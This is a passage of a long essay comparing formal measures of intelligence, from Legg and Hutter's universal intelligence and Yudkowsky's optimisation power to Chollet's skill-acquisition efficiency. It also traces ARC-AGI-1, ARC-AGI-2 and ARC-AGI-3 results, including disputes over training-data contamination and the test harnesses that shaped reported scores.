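Legg and Hutter's measure favours simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the four numbers, but gives 58 as the fifth. IQ tests mark 10 as correct, so they reward people for using Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter wanted their measure to do the same on average, even though sensible reasoning sometimes fails. They imagine someone who lays out twenty $10 notes and hands one over each time you say "yes", but will shoot you if you say it in the thirteenth round. Saying "yes" in that round is still the intelligent choice, even though someone not intelligent enough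 to notice the pattern might survive by luck.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. That appeal does have a gap, because Occam's razor is advice about what to believe, and it doesn't follow that success in a simple environment should count for more. Simple environments are also not always easier, since an extremely complex environment can give the full reward whatever the agent does.

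The formula distinguishes general agents from specialists. Deep Blue scores very low because chess is a single environment with a small weight. Legg and Hutter compare it with a crude learner that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation, repeats that action 90 per cent of the time and otherwise acts at random. The crude learner would score higher because it can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had devised earlier, gets the highest possible score, but no computer can run it. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected future reward.

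### A ranking that depends on the reference machine

Suppose that only three environments exist, with complexities of 2, 5 and 8 bits. Their weights are then 1/4, 1/32 and 1/256. Policy A earns a reward of 1 in the first environment only, while policy B earns 1 in each of the other two but nothing in the first. A scores 0.25 and B about 0.035, so by this measure A is about seven times as intelligent as B, although B succeeds in twice as many environments.

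But complexity depends on the reference machine, much as the length of a program depends on the programming language. Describing chess takes many lines in most languages, but only one word in a language with a built-in chess command. Suppose that on a second machine the same three environments have complexities of 8, 5 and 2 bits. A now scores about 0.004 and B about 0.28, so by this measure B is 72 times as intelligent as A, even though neither policy has changed.

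Changing the reference machine can change the weights greatly, even though a well-known theorem limits its effect on complexity. Any universal machine can imitate any other by running a translation program, so changing machines adds at most the length of that program to any complexity. In the example, the difference is 6 bits, which would hardly matter for an object with a complexity of a million bits. But the weights are 2^(−K), so 6 bits change a weight by a factor of 64, and 100 bits could change it by a factor of about 10³⁰. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a new reference machine could change the ranking, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple.

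*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves how large the effect can be without such a restriction. For any policy that a computer can carry out, it shows how to build a reference machine on which that policy scores almost as high as any policy can. If the policy is to do nothing, the machine gives most of the weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent does nothing but gives zero reward forever once it does anything else. An AIXI that uses this machine to judge what is likely would also do nothing, unless it expected almost no reward from that. It would never learn that acting does not end all reward, because it could find out only by acting. The paper also proves that some AIXIs built in this way score close to the minimum on an ordinary machine.

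Leike and Hutter can also rig the measure against a given AIXI. They look up its first action and build a machine that gives 99.9 per cent of the weight to an environment where that action leads to zero reward forever and every other action leads to full reward. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, and an agent that starts with any other action scores at least 0.999. Hutter helped to invent the measure, but he and Leike conclude that it is "entirely subjective".

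These machines are contrived, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a "natural" machine for the measure to use instead. Hibbard (2008) had already shown that the measure is biased unless someone restricts the choice of machine. One could allow only machines that can imitate some standard machine using a short translation program, but then someone has to choose the standard. This rule might not exclude much, either. Leike and Hutter calculate that a machine rigged so that AIXI follows a favoured policy, unless it expects less than a thousandth of the possible reward, needs only 10 extra bits to imitate an ordinary machine. Translation in the other direction needs a longer program, because it has to describe the favoured policy, but a policy such as "do nothing" has a short description.

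Anyone who can choose the reference machine can therefore choose which agent scores highest, as with the choice of Q in Dhar and colleagues' definition. Fixing a simple machine in advance would prevent this and make the measure quite hard to game, because a trick that works in one environment adds very little to the total.

However, the same is true of any particular complex skill. If describing chess takes 1,000 bits, perfect chess adds at most 2^(−1000), or about 10^(−301), to the score. Someone optimising the formula would gain more from a slight improvement at an extremely simple game than from mastering medicine. Complex environments still matter collectively because there are so many, which favours the ability to learn over knowledge of any one environment. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI. Google's self-driving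 system would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving, but it starts out knowing about roads.

A developer could also score well by storing answers. Leike and Hutter's version of the measure gives less weight to later rewards, so almost all of the score comes from the first k steps, for some large enough k. A table of what AIXI would do in every possible situation up to step k would score almost as well as AIXI. Such a table is a more general form of Ned Block's conversation machine, and just as impractical. Legg and Hutter had already replied to Block that they "simply do not care" whether an agent succeeds by a clever algorithm or a gigantic table, as long as it succeeds widely.

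### Testing for a quantity that nobody can compute

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no general method can compute Kolmogorov complexity. Confirming that a program is the shortest would require knowing what every shorter program does, but some of those run for ever, and there is no general way to prove which ones do.

Legg and Hutter defend their definition by comparing it to the definition of randomness. Roughly, a sequence is random if no program much shorter than the sequence itself can produce it. Like universal intelligence, this property can't be computed, so statisticians instead check a sequence for many specific patterns. If they defined randomness as passing those checks, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter conclude that researchers should define a concept in its strongest form and keep improving the tests, rather than redefine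 the concept to fit a test.

That is a good answer to strict operationalism, and it gives people grounds to reject a test that developers have gamed. But developers can only optimise what they can measure, so they will still optimise the tests.

The first practical tests replaced Kolmogorov complexity with Leonid Levin's version, which also counts running time and is computable. In the 1990s, José Hernández-Orallo used it to create the C-test, a set of letter series of known complexity. The series a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9, and the next letter is m. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12, and the next letter is g, because two series alternate. A formula, rather than the test-writer's intuition, determines how hard each question is. But a programmer who knew the form of the questions could write a special program for them, as Sanghi and Dowe did for ordinary IQ tests.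 Legg and Hutter also objected that the subject of a C-test only observes and never acts.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, proposed an interactive version, the anytime intelligence test. The tester may not know whether the subject is an ape, a person or a very fast machine, so the test starts with short episodes in very simple environments. The environments become more complex when the subject does well and simpler when it does badly. The tester can stop at any time, but a longer test gives a better estimate. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe balanced the rewards so that random behaviour earns zero on average, and left out environments where one early mistake makes all later actions pointless. According to the anYnt project's *Anytime Universal Intelligence*, the ultimate goal was a single practical way for science to measure apes, humans and machines.

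In 2011, Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues gave a prototype test to people and to Q-learning, a simple learning algorithm, and the scores were similar. The environments may have been too simple, or the sessions too short, to show what people can do. But people and Q-learning may also have roughly similar Υ. Legg and Hutter had wondered whether humans have much universal intelligence, given how much of the brain is specialised for processing human senses. If people score no better than Q-learning on Υ, then Υ measures something other than what most people mean by intelligence.

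Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, took the more direct approach of generating random programs in a minimal programming language and using them as environments. Their ranking of several learning algorithms was much as researchers would have expected. The ranking still depends on the choice of language, for the reasons Leike and Hutter later gave.

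### Optimisation power in bits

Yudkowsky's October 2008 blog post *Measuring Optimization Power* proposes judging a mind by how improbable its results would be without it. This measure does not require a list of environments. It uses the fraction of all possible outcomes that the mind would like at least as much as the one it got. The optimisation power in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the reciprocal of that fraction, so each extra bit means the fraction is half as large.

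Suppose a librarian wants ten books in alphabetical order. Only one of the 3,628,800 possible arrangements is correct, so a librarian who achieves it has exerted about 21.8 bits of optimisation. If a second arrangement were equally good, the figure would be 20.8 bits. A librarian who gets an arrangement in the best 1 per cent has exerted at least 6.6 bits.

The calculation requires a baseline as well as a preference. If a colleague would have sorted the books anyway nine times out of ten, the librarian's success scores only about 0.15 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) makes this baseline explicit as a default distribution over outcomes, the outcomes expected if the agent did nothing or took some default action. The baseline partly determines the score, as the reference machine does for universal intelligence.

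An observer also has to work out what the mind wants, because any sequence of 30 coin tosses is a 30-bit achievement if someone wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky proposes crediting a mind with a goal only when doing so shortens the description of what happens. The goal of having books in alphabetical order passes this test because it takes a few words to state and lets the observer predict the position of every book.

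A high number of bits doesn't mean a problem was hard. A commenter compared two tasks that each require a string of ten million bits. In the first, no two neighbouring bits may be the same. Only two strings qualify, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimisation, but a few lines of code can produce one. In the second, the string must play as a pleasant song when read as an MP3 file. Many more strings qualify, so success counts as fewer bits, although writing a song is much harder. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only because people see the short program at once, and that it would be extremely hard for someone trying strings at random. He is right, but this means that optimisation power measures how small the target is, not how much thought it takes to hit it.

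The goal also limits the score. Another commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined an AI whose only goal is that a particular coin not land heads on its next toss. It can never exert more than about 1 bit of optimisation power, even if it vaporises the coin and then builds a structure around the Sun to power its checks that the coin is gone.

Yudkowsky defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", not as bits of optimisation power in a single domain. He accepted that nobody can calculate exact optimisation power for most real problems.

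### Prediction and steering

Yudkowsky and Soares later divided the work of intelligence into prediction and steering. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, online notes to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they compare intelligence to an engine. A rocket engine and a hamster's muscles have little in common inside, but both turn other forms of energy into motion. Likewise, an intelligence is anything that predicts what will happen and steers towards some outcomes rather than others. For example, the stock market predicts share prices better than almost anyone, and the chess program Stockfish steers games towards checkmate.

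They argue that there is essentially one good way to score predictions, which is to take the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Suppose a forecaster believes there is an 80 per cent chance of rain. If the score is the probability itself, saying 80 per cent scores 0.68 on average and saying 100 per cent scores 0.8, so the forecaster does better by exaggerating. If the score is the base-2 logarithm, the honest answer of 80 per cent averages −0.72, saying 99 per cent averages −1.34, and saying 100 per cent risks a score of minus infinity. The logarithm also gives the same total whether one treats rain and wind as two questions or as one combined question.

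Steering has no such rule because its destination is a free parameter. If Alice hates pineapple, Bob loves it, and both end up with pineapple pizza, Bob has steered well and Alice badly. Two excellent predictors with the same information will tend to agree, whereas people can steer excellently towards opposing goals, as generals on opposite sides of a war can. Yudkowsky and Soares do not think that a mind contains separate modules for prediction and steering. Predicting the physical world can require experiments, and planning them involves steering.

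The logarithmic rule gives a way to score answers but does not specify which questions to ask. A system that predicts only share prices could score very well, so a general measure also needs a set of questions and a weight for each.

Prediction has nonetheless proved an unusually good thing to optimise. A program that predicts text well can also compress it well, and in 1999 Matthew Mahoney proposed compression as a replacement for the Turing test. When *Universal Intelligence* was published, the best programs compressed English to about 1.5 bits per character, while people's guesses implied about 1 bit. Legg and Hutter noted that it was unclear whether a powerful compressor would easily lead to a general-purpose AI. Developers have since trained large language models on essentially this measure, with the broad gains described earlier. Memorising text and learning common phrases improve the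 score at first, but with enough varied text they probably stop helping, and further progress requires some grasp of what the text is about.

### A billion dollars, a password and Stalin

*"Intelligence" vs. other capabilities and resources* presents an objection to Legg and Hutter's informal definition. A gift of a billion dollars would greatly increase a person's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments without making them more intelligent.

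A commenter replied that the formula avoids this problem because Υ evaluates only the policy, and money is part of the environment's state. In effect, the formula tests the same policy in every environment without carrying over a bank balance. The poster answered that charisma and physical strength seem to belong to the person as much as intelligence does. The commenter accepted that a policy might include social skills, but not strong muscles.

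The reply works for the formula only because the formula draws a sharp line between agent and environment. In practice the line is much less clear. A language model does better when developers give it a search engine, a memory and more computing time, and someone has to decide which of these belong to the agent.

Optimisation power is more vulnerable, because it measures results in one actual situation. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post imagined telling a village idiot the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. The idiot can now achieve more than Einstein, by taking an action that Einstein wouldn't think of. This advantage comes from what the idiot knows, so we can't dismiss it as something outside the mind. The idiot's Υ would hardly change, since the password helps in very few possible environments. The opposite problem arises with a brilliant AI that can't affect anything outside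 itself, because its optimisation power is zero.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, argues that defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains confuses it with power. By that definition, Donald Trump would be the most intelligent person alive, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin, and Stalin would be the most intelligent person who ever lived. Patel notes that physicists do not run the world, and thinks power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. On his account, Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider his government legitimate.

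This criticism of the definition is weaker than it looks, because Stalin achieved his goals in a single environment, starting from an extraordinary position. The definition covers many other environments, including being a junior chemist or a shopkeeper in a foreign town, and nobody knows whether he would do exceptionally well in those. But Patel is right to reject the common inference that more capable AI systems will be good at acquiring power, since developers are making them more capable by training them on particular valuable tasks, such as coding.

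Patel adds that intelligence may matter more for groups than for individuals. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. A commenter used this point to argue against Patel's reassuring conclusion. Among humans, scientific understanding and authority belong to different people, and it takes a society to combine them. Thousands of near-identical copies of one AI might have both, and might cooperate more easily than people do.

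### What the repairs cost

One repair is to define intelligence as "optimization power divided by resources used", as *What is Intelligence?* suggests. It was published by MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded. Under this definition, an heir who needs a billion dollars to get what someone else gets with a thousand is the less intelligent of the two. Yudkowsky wanted a correction of this kind so that natural selection, which had billions of years to work with, would not look as intelligent as human engineers.

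The economist Robin Hanson objected that simple division makes little sense and proposed using a production function, which describes how output depends on each of several inputs. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky admitted that his own division was "handwaving". A mind that achieves 40 bits with a trillion operations has the same ratio as one that achieves 80 bits with two trillion. But bits are logarithmic, so the second mind has hit a target about a trillion times smaller with only twice the computing. Time, memory, money and knowledge also have no obvious common unit. Market prices would provide one, but they reflect what buyers currently think these resources are worth, and a more intelligent system might value them quite differently. Yudkowsky concluded that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another only if it does better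 with the same resources, and many pairs of minds cannot be ranked.

Dividing optimisation power by the number of operations can also reward trivial programs. A program that prints ten million alternating bits might take around ten million operations, so it would score about 1 bit per operation, some 25 billion times the ratio of either mind in Yudkowsky's example. Requiring success across many domains would exclude it, but someone must then choose the domains and their weights.

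Legg and Hutter reject the repair. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. This seems right about how people ordinarily use the word. Their formula already gives agents a higher score for learning from few observations, though not for using little computing power. François Chollet later defined intelligence by a related kind of efficiency, how efficiently a system acquires skills.

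Another repair is to count only cognitive work. *"Intelligence" vs. other capabilities and resources* suggests that intelligence helps an agent both choose good plans and carry them out, whereas wealth and charisma mainly help with carrying them out, so giving money to someone with a bad plan may only make things worse. The drawback is that results alone no longer show how intelligent an agent is. If a company succeeds, an observer has to find out whether it had a better plan or a larger budget. The distinction is also blurred, because winning over an investor is part of carrying out a plan and takes a lot of thought.

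MIRI mentions a third option, which is to fix a standard set of goals and environments, weighted towards those that people care about, with a penalty for using resources. Science would count for more than abstract painting, and success in the solar system for more than success inside a black hole. This would avoid Υ's emphasis on very simple games, but it would mean giving up on a measure that doesn't depend on human interests.

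### A definition without goals

Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, argues that goals and rewards fit some systems badly, such as image generators. Ng instead defines intelligence as the ability to produce more examples of a concept when given some examples of it. The formal version uses a set of "distinguishers", judges or programs that score each example between 0 and 1. A system is ε-intelligent for a concept if every distinguisher's overall score for the system's output is within ε of its overall score for the originals. For example, if critics can't tell a system's drawings from those of the Japanese animation studio Studio Ghibli, the system is, by this definition, intelligent with respect to Ghibli-style images.

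With human conversation as the concept and human judges as the distinguishers, the definition becomes Turing's game. With letter series as the concept, it becomes the C-test, and with reward-maximising behaviour in an environment, it covers part of what Legg and Hutter measure. But the result depends on the chosen concept and judges, so the definition still faces the problem of weighting tasks. Ng also notes that judges can't verify performance beyond their own ability to tell examples apart.

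A more basic problem is that copying satisfies the definition. A system that returns the original examples unchanged, as a photocopier does with a drawing, gets a difference of exactly zero and so counts as perfectly intelligent with respect to them. The formula doesn't require new examples, though it could be amended to, and Ng accepts that systems relying heavily on memorisation can qualify. Ng also counts a language model with fixed parameters as intelligent even if it can no longer learn, and treats the ability to move on to new concepts as a separate dimension. Woodrow would treat that ability as intelligence itself, since he defined intelligence as the capacity to acquire capacity.

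## Chollet's definition and the three ARC tests

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much new skill a system gains from a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. He thus made something like Woodrow's capacity to acquire capacity the whole definition. He also published a test of this ability. Commercial models now score above 90 per cent on that test and both its successors, but it is still hard to say whether they have the ability he defined.

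### How developers buy skill

Chollet objected to chess and video games as tests of intelligence because developers can produce as much skill as they like at a task they know in advance, either by building in knowledge, as Deep Blue's engineers did, or by supplying training data. He imagines a program that stores every situation it has met along with a good response, and handles a new situation by copying the response to the most similar old one. The program barely generalises, but with unlimited training data it could master any video game.

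OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, came fairly close to this. It learned from 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players. But it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to win.

A person must learn chess to play it well, but a chess program plays without having learned. Chollet therefore thinks the critics behind the AI effect had a point, because the intelligence belonged to the researchers who devised the program. On this view, the only skill that demonstrates intelligence in a machine is skill at learning a wide range of unfamiliar tasks.

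### The formula

Chollet measures a system's intelligence over a chosen range of tasks. In slightly simplified notation, the formula is

I = Avg_T [ ω_T θ_T Σ_C p_C × GD / (P + E) ]

- T is a task, and Avg_T takes the average over all the tasks in the range.
- θ_T is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω_T is how much people value reaching it.
- C is a course of practice that brings the system up to that level, and p_C is its probability. A system that often fails to learn the task gets a lower total.
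- P stands for priors, the share of the shortest solution that the system already contains when it starts.
- E stands for experience, the relevant information in the practice that is new to the system, measured on the same scale as P.
- GD is generalisation difficulty, the share of the solution that does not follow from the system's starting state and the shortest program that does perfectly in practice.

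Generalisation difficulty (GD), the least familiar of these, is high when the shortest program that fits the practice data needs a lot of rewriting before it works in the test. Suppose the practice data are two points on a line, −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". One of the shortest programs that fit both points labels every positive number "true". If the next point is −0.1 and its label is "true", that program gets it wrong. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right.

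Suppose that three systems learn the same task equally well, so a test of skill would give them the same score. The task's shortest solution is 100 bits long, and value and skill both equal 1. The first system starts with 10 of those bits and learns the other 90 from practice, so P + E is 1. If GD is 0.6, the system scores 0.6. The second starts with the same 10 bits but learns slowly, and has to see the same information repeatedly until its experience adds up to 290 bits. P + E is then 3, so it scores 0.2. Developers built 80 of the bits into the third system, which leaves only 20 to learn and lowers GD to, say, 0.1. P + E is still 1, so it scores 0.1.

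Nobody can compute the formula exactly, because it relies on Kolmogorov complexity. Someone also has to choose the tasks and their values. Chollet accepts that this choice is subjective and recommends tasks that matter to people. He argues that human intelligence is specialised. For example, people easily find a nearly shortest route through a few points on a map, but they are worse than one of the simplest algorithms at finding the longest route.

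*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to Chollet, accepts that skill-acquisition efficiency is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it. Chollet wanted a target for research and did not claim that the everyday notion could be reduced in this way. He suggested that developers could optimise a computable approximation of his formula, so the quality of that approximation is unusually important.

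### ARC-AGI-1

Chollet's test, now called ARC-AGI-1 (ARC stands for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus), contains 1,000 puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle gives about three example input grids with their correct outputs. In one puzzle, each input shows a red shape some distance from a blue one, and in the output the red shape has moved until it touches the blue one. The solver then gets a new input and has to draw the output, choosing its size and the colour of every cell. One wrong cell makes the answer wrong, though Chollet allowed three tries.

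The puzzles assume only what psychologists call Core Knowledge, which people seem to have from birth or soon after. It includes basic counting and geometry, as well as the ideas that objects hold together and persist and that some things pursue goals. The puzzles use no words, and each is meant to be unique, so that a solver can't recall the answer.

The meaning of an ARC score depends on who could see the questions. Anyone can study the public puzzles and train on them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded with Mike Knoop to run the tests, tests commercial models on a semi-private set. Testers must send these questions to the companies' servers, which creates a small risk of leaks. Contest entries run offline on a private set that very few people have seen.

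According to the foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the winner of the first contest in 2020 solved about 20 per cent of the private puzzles by brute force. In this method, the programmer supplies what Chollet calls priors, in the form of a library of simple operations on grids, and the program tries combinations of them until one turns every example input into its output. This remained the main approach for another three years.

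The next advance was test-time training, in which a network keeps learning from the examples in the puzzle it is trying to solve. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) credits Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman with using it first, in 2023. By the end of 2024, the technique had raised the best contest score on the private set to 53.5 per cent.

Large language models did badly until the end of 2024. GPT-3 scored 0 per cent in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5 per cent in 2024, according to a statement by Chollet that the programmer Simon Willison (2024) reproduced. OpenAI's o3, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, then scored 75.7 per cent on the semi-private set within the leaderboard's $10,000 limit on computing costs, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computing. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training puzzles, which the rules allowed. Chollet called the result a surprising and important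 jump, and said that o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way that earlier GPT models could not.

I think he was right about o3, but the score alone does not establish it. ARC Prize reports that a network with only about 7 million parameters, a tiny fraction of a large language model's size, later solved about 45 per cent of ARC-AGI-1. Another program reached between 20 and 34 per cent with no prior training. Nobody would expect either to write software or hold a conversation. Later models provide better evidence that o3 marked a real change, which ARC-AGI-1 detected and most benchmarks missed. Models that reason before answering soon became much more useful for programming, while models that answer without reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026.

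### ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize responded in March 2025 by releasing ARC-AGI-2. The format stayed the same, but the puzzles needed more steps, such as applying several rules in sequence or working out what a symbol stood for. People took about five minutes per puzzle on average, compared with 30 seconds for the first set.

*ARC-AGI-2* (2025) describes the contest rules. Each entry runs offline on four graphics processors and faces 120 semi-private and 120 private puzzles. The grand prize requires at least 85 per cent on the private ones. The best entry in 2025 scored 24 per cent, using a small language model, synthetic puzzles and test-time training. ARC Prize put the best commercial model at 37.6 per cent that December. That model cost $2.20 a puzzle, compared with $0.20 for the winning entry. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports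 that the startup Poetiq reached 75 per cent with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and its own software, but only on the public puzzles.

A year later, entrants had beaten the test. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, scored 91.25 per cent on the private set in the 2026 contest, and that three other teams also passed 85 per cent. The best commercial model, GPT-6.2, scored 95.8 per cent.

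Many of the successful systems improve their answers in a loop. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) describes how the leading entries of 2025 proposed a solution, checked it, and revised it until it stopped changing. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) explains a 2026 entry that scored 87.22 per cent on the contest's public leaderboard, which uses hidden puzzles. In this entry, several copies of an openly available language model separately write programs to transform the grids and test the programs on the examples. Another copy inspects and revises their answers. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices rather than to any single component.

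Built-in knowledge accounts for some of the success on these puzzles. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a solver that uses only search and hand-written pattern detectors based on Core Knowledge, with no neural network. The program solved 13.33 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using 30 seconds of processor time on each.

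Training data probably accounts for more. A developer can ask a model to invent puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then train it on the successful reasoning, and repeat this millions of times. The report *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that something like this happened with the first two tests, by accident or on purpose. In its example, Google's Gemini 3 received grids of bare numbers, in a prompt that didn't mention ARC, and its reasoning used ARC's colours for them, calling 3 green and 6 magenta. The model's training data must therefore have included the ARC format, but the public puzzles had been on the internet for years, and the example doesn't show how much the exposure helped.

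Chollet warned in 2019 that a good test should avoid tasks for which developers can generate new data at will. Grid puzzles turned out to be such tasks, so developers could generate training data for ARC as they had for Dota 2. This supports the criticism in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) that the ARC tests may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence.

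### ARC-AGI-3

For the third test, released in March 2026, ARC Prize replaced puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the aim. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. ARC Prize claims that people can solve every game, meaning that at least two of about ten testers finished each one on their first encounter.

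There are 135 games: 25 public, 55 semi-private and 55 private. The public ones are easier and cover fewer kinds of rule, so practising on them should help less than it did with the grid puzzles. To keep the games distinct, the designers treated two games as too similar if one program could play both while being less than half as long as two separate programs.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the AI takes a actions, it earns (h/a)² for that level, with a cap on the reward for beating the baseline. An AI that takes 20 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 25 per cent. Official runs stop at five times the human baseline, and unfinished levels earn nothing. Each level is weighted by its number, so in a five-level game, an AI that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40 per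 cent.

Matching the baseline is harder than matching a typical tester, because the baseline is the median for only those people who completed the level. OpenAI later estimated that the average tester would have scored 48 per cent on the public games.

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the leading models on the semi-private set, with 0.5 per cent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recordings of two later models to explain why they did no better. The models identified what a key did but failed to infer a rule of the game from it, or they mistook the game for Tetris or Frogger. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions despite wrongly inferring that clicking teleported its character, but it never recovered on the second level, which required the true rule.

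In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent on the semi-private games. By then, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models were scoring up to 92.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. Either skill at the puzzles did not carry over, or something else limited the model's score on the games.

### The harness dispute

OpenAI blamed the harness, the software that controls a model's tools, its memory and what it sees during a test. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders explain that ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and the short notes it had written with them, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh each time. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

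OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with "compaction", in which the system summarises a long record and carries on. OpenAI uses these settings in its own products. With them, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced a sixth as much text. In *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), the same model scored 85.1 per cent on those games with a more elaborate harness, which had it build a working model of each game and predict the result of each batch of actions.

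ARC Prize kept its harness plain because a harness can raise scores on some games without helping on others. Before the launch, it hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games and then tried them on the rest. One harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another. ARC Prize also released a harness that scores 100 per cent on all the public games by replaying human moves. It therefore keeps public-game scores off its official leaderboard. Developers can post them on a separate leaderboard, where a system reached 100 per cent in July (ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*).

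When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it on the semi-private games in two setups. With the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves, it scored 62.7 per cent. With a "provider adapter", which preserves the model's reasoning and uses compaction, it scored 99.9 per cent and cost less to run. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports a score of 96.7 per cent for the adapter with reasoning set to "none", well above the standard harness's score with reasoning at its maximum.

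Later models show similar gaps. The first three models in this table got their best results with the adapter. ARC Prize's list doesn't show which harness produced the best result for Claude Fable 5.2.

| Model | Standard harness | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the standard harness. The objection is right, but Astra's 62.7 per cent on the standard harness is still a huge improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3 per cent with OpenAI's settings, even on the easier public games, so the adapter can't explain most of Astra's lead.

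A harness should be judged by the information it adds. Replaying human moves gives the model the answers, and instructions written for this kind of game give it priors that a human tester would not have on arrival. Letting a model remember its own reasoning adds no information about the games, and human testers could also remember their thoughts between key presses. I would therefore accept 99.9 per cent as a fair result for the system that OpenAI sells. The standard harness is still useful for comparing models under identical conditions, although the ranking then depends partly on how well each model performs without its earlier reasoning. Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra under the standard harness but trails it in the column of best results.

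### What the action score leaves out

With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) had treated action efficiency as a measure of learning efficiency. By that measure, which is close to Chollet's definition, Astra would be a better learner than most people.

Chollet's definition divides by all of a system's relevant priors and experience, whereas ARC-AGI-3 counts only actions inside the game. Suppose two systems each finish a new game in 20 actions, but one has never seen anything like it and the other has practised on a million similar games generated by its developers. Both get the same ARC-AGI-3 score, while Chollet's formula would rate the second much lower because its practice raises P and lowers GD. The designers tried to deal with this by making the hidden games unlike anything public,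 which works only to the extent that the games really are different.

A model can also reason for any length of time between actions, and its score doesn't account for the cost. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game if it covers one attempt at each of the 55 semi-private games. Human testers received less than $18 per game. Chollet deliberately left computation out of his definition in 2019, while noting that others might want to include it, so this is a limit of both the definition and the test.

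### Has the capability arrived?

The recordings of Astra's play are the best evidence that it has. Astra invented a compact notation for each game that recorded where objects were, what each control did and which changes to make in what order. In a separate run with programming tools, it wrote a navigation program for a maze game, added other programs as it met combat and moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had failed to do exactly these things in May.

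ARC Prize had also predicted that even an AI that could finish the games would need many more actions than a person, and it says this turned out to be wrong for the best models. A system that had only memorised similar games might recognise familiar rules quickly, but it would be unlikely to do so on almost every level of 55 games that the designers had tried to make unfamiliar.

Some evidence also comes from outside the test. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a video game released after the model's training data ended, though people have written at length about the first game. ARC Prize connects the 2026 results with recent AI proofs in mathematics, including that of the Riemann hypothesis, which it thinks draw on the same abilities to set goals, plan, remember and explore.

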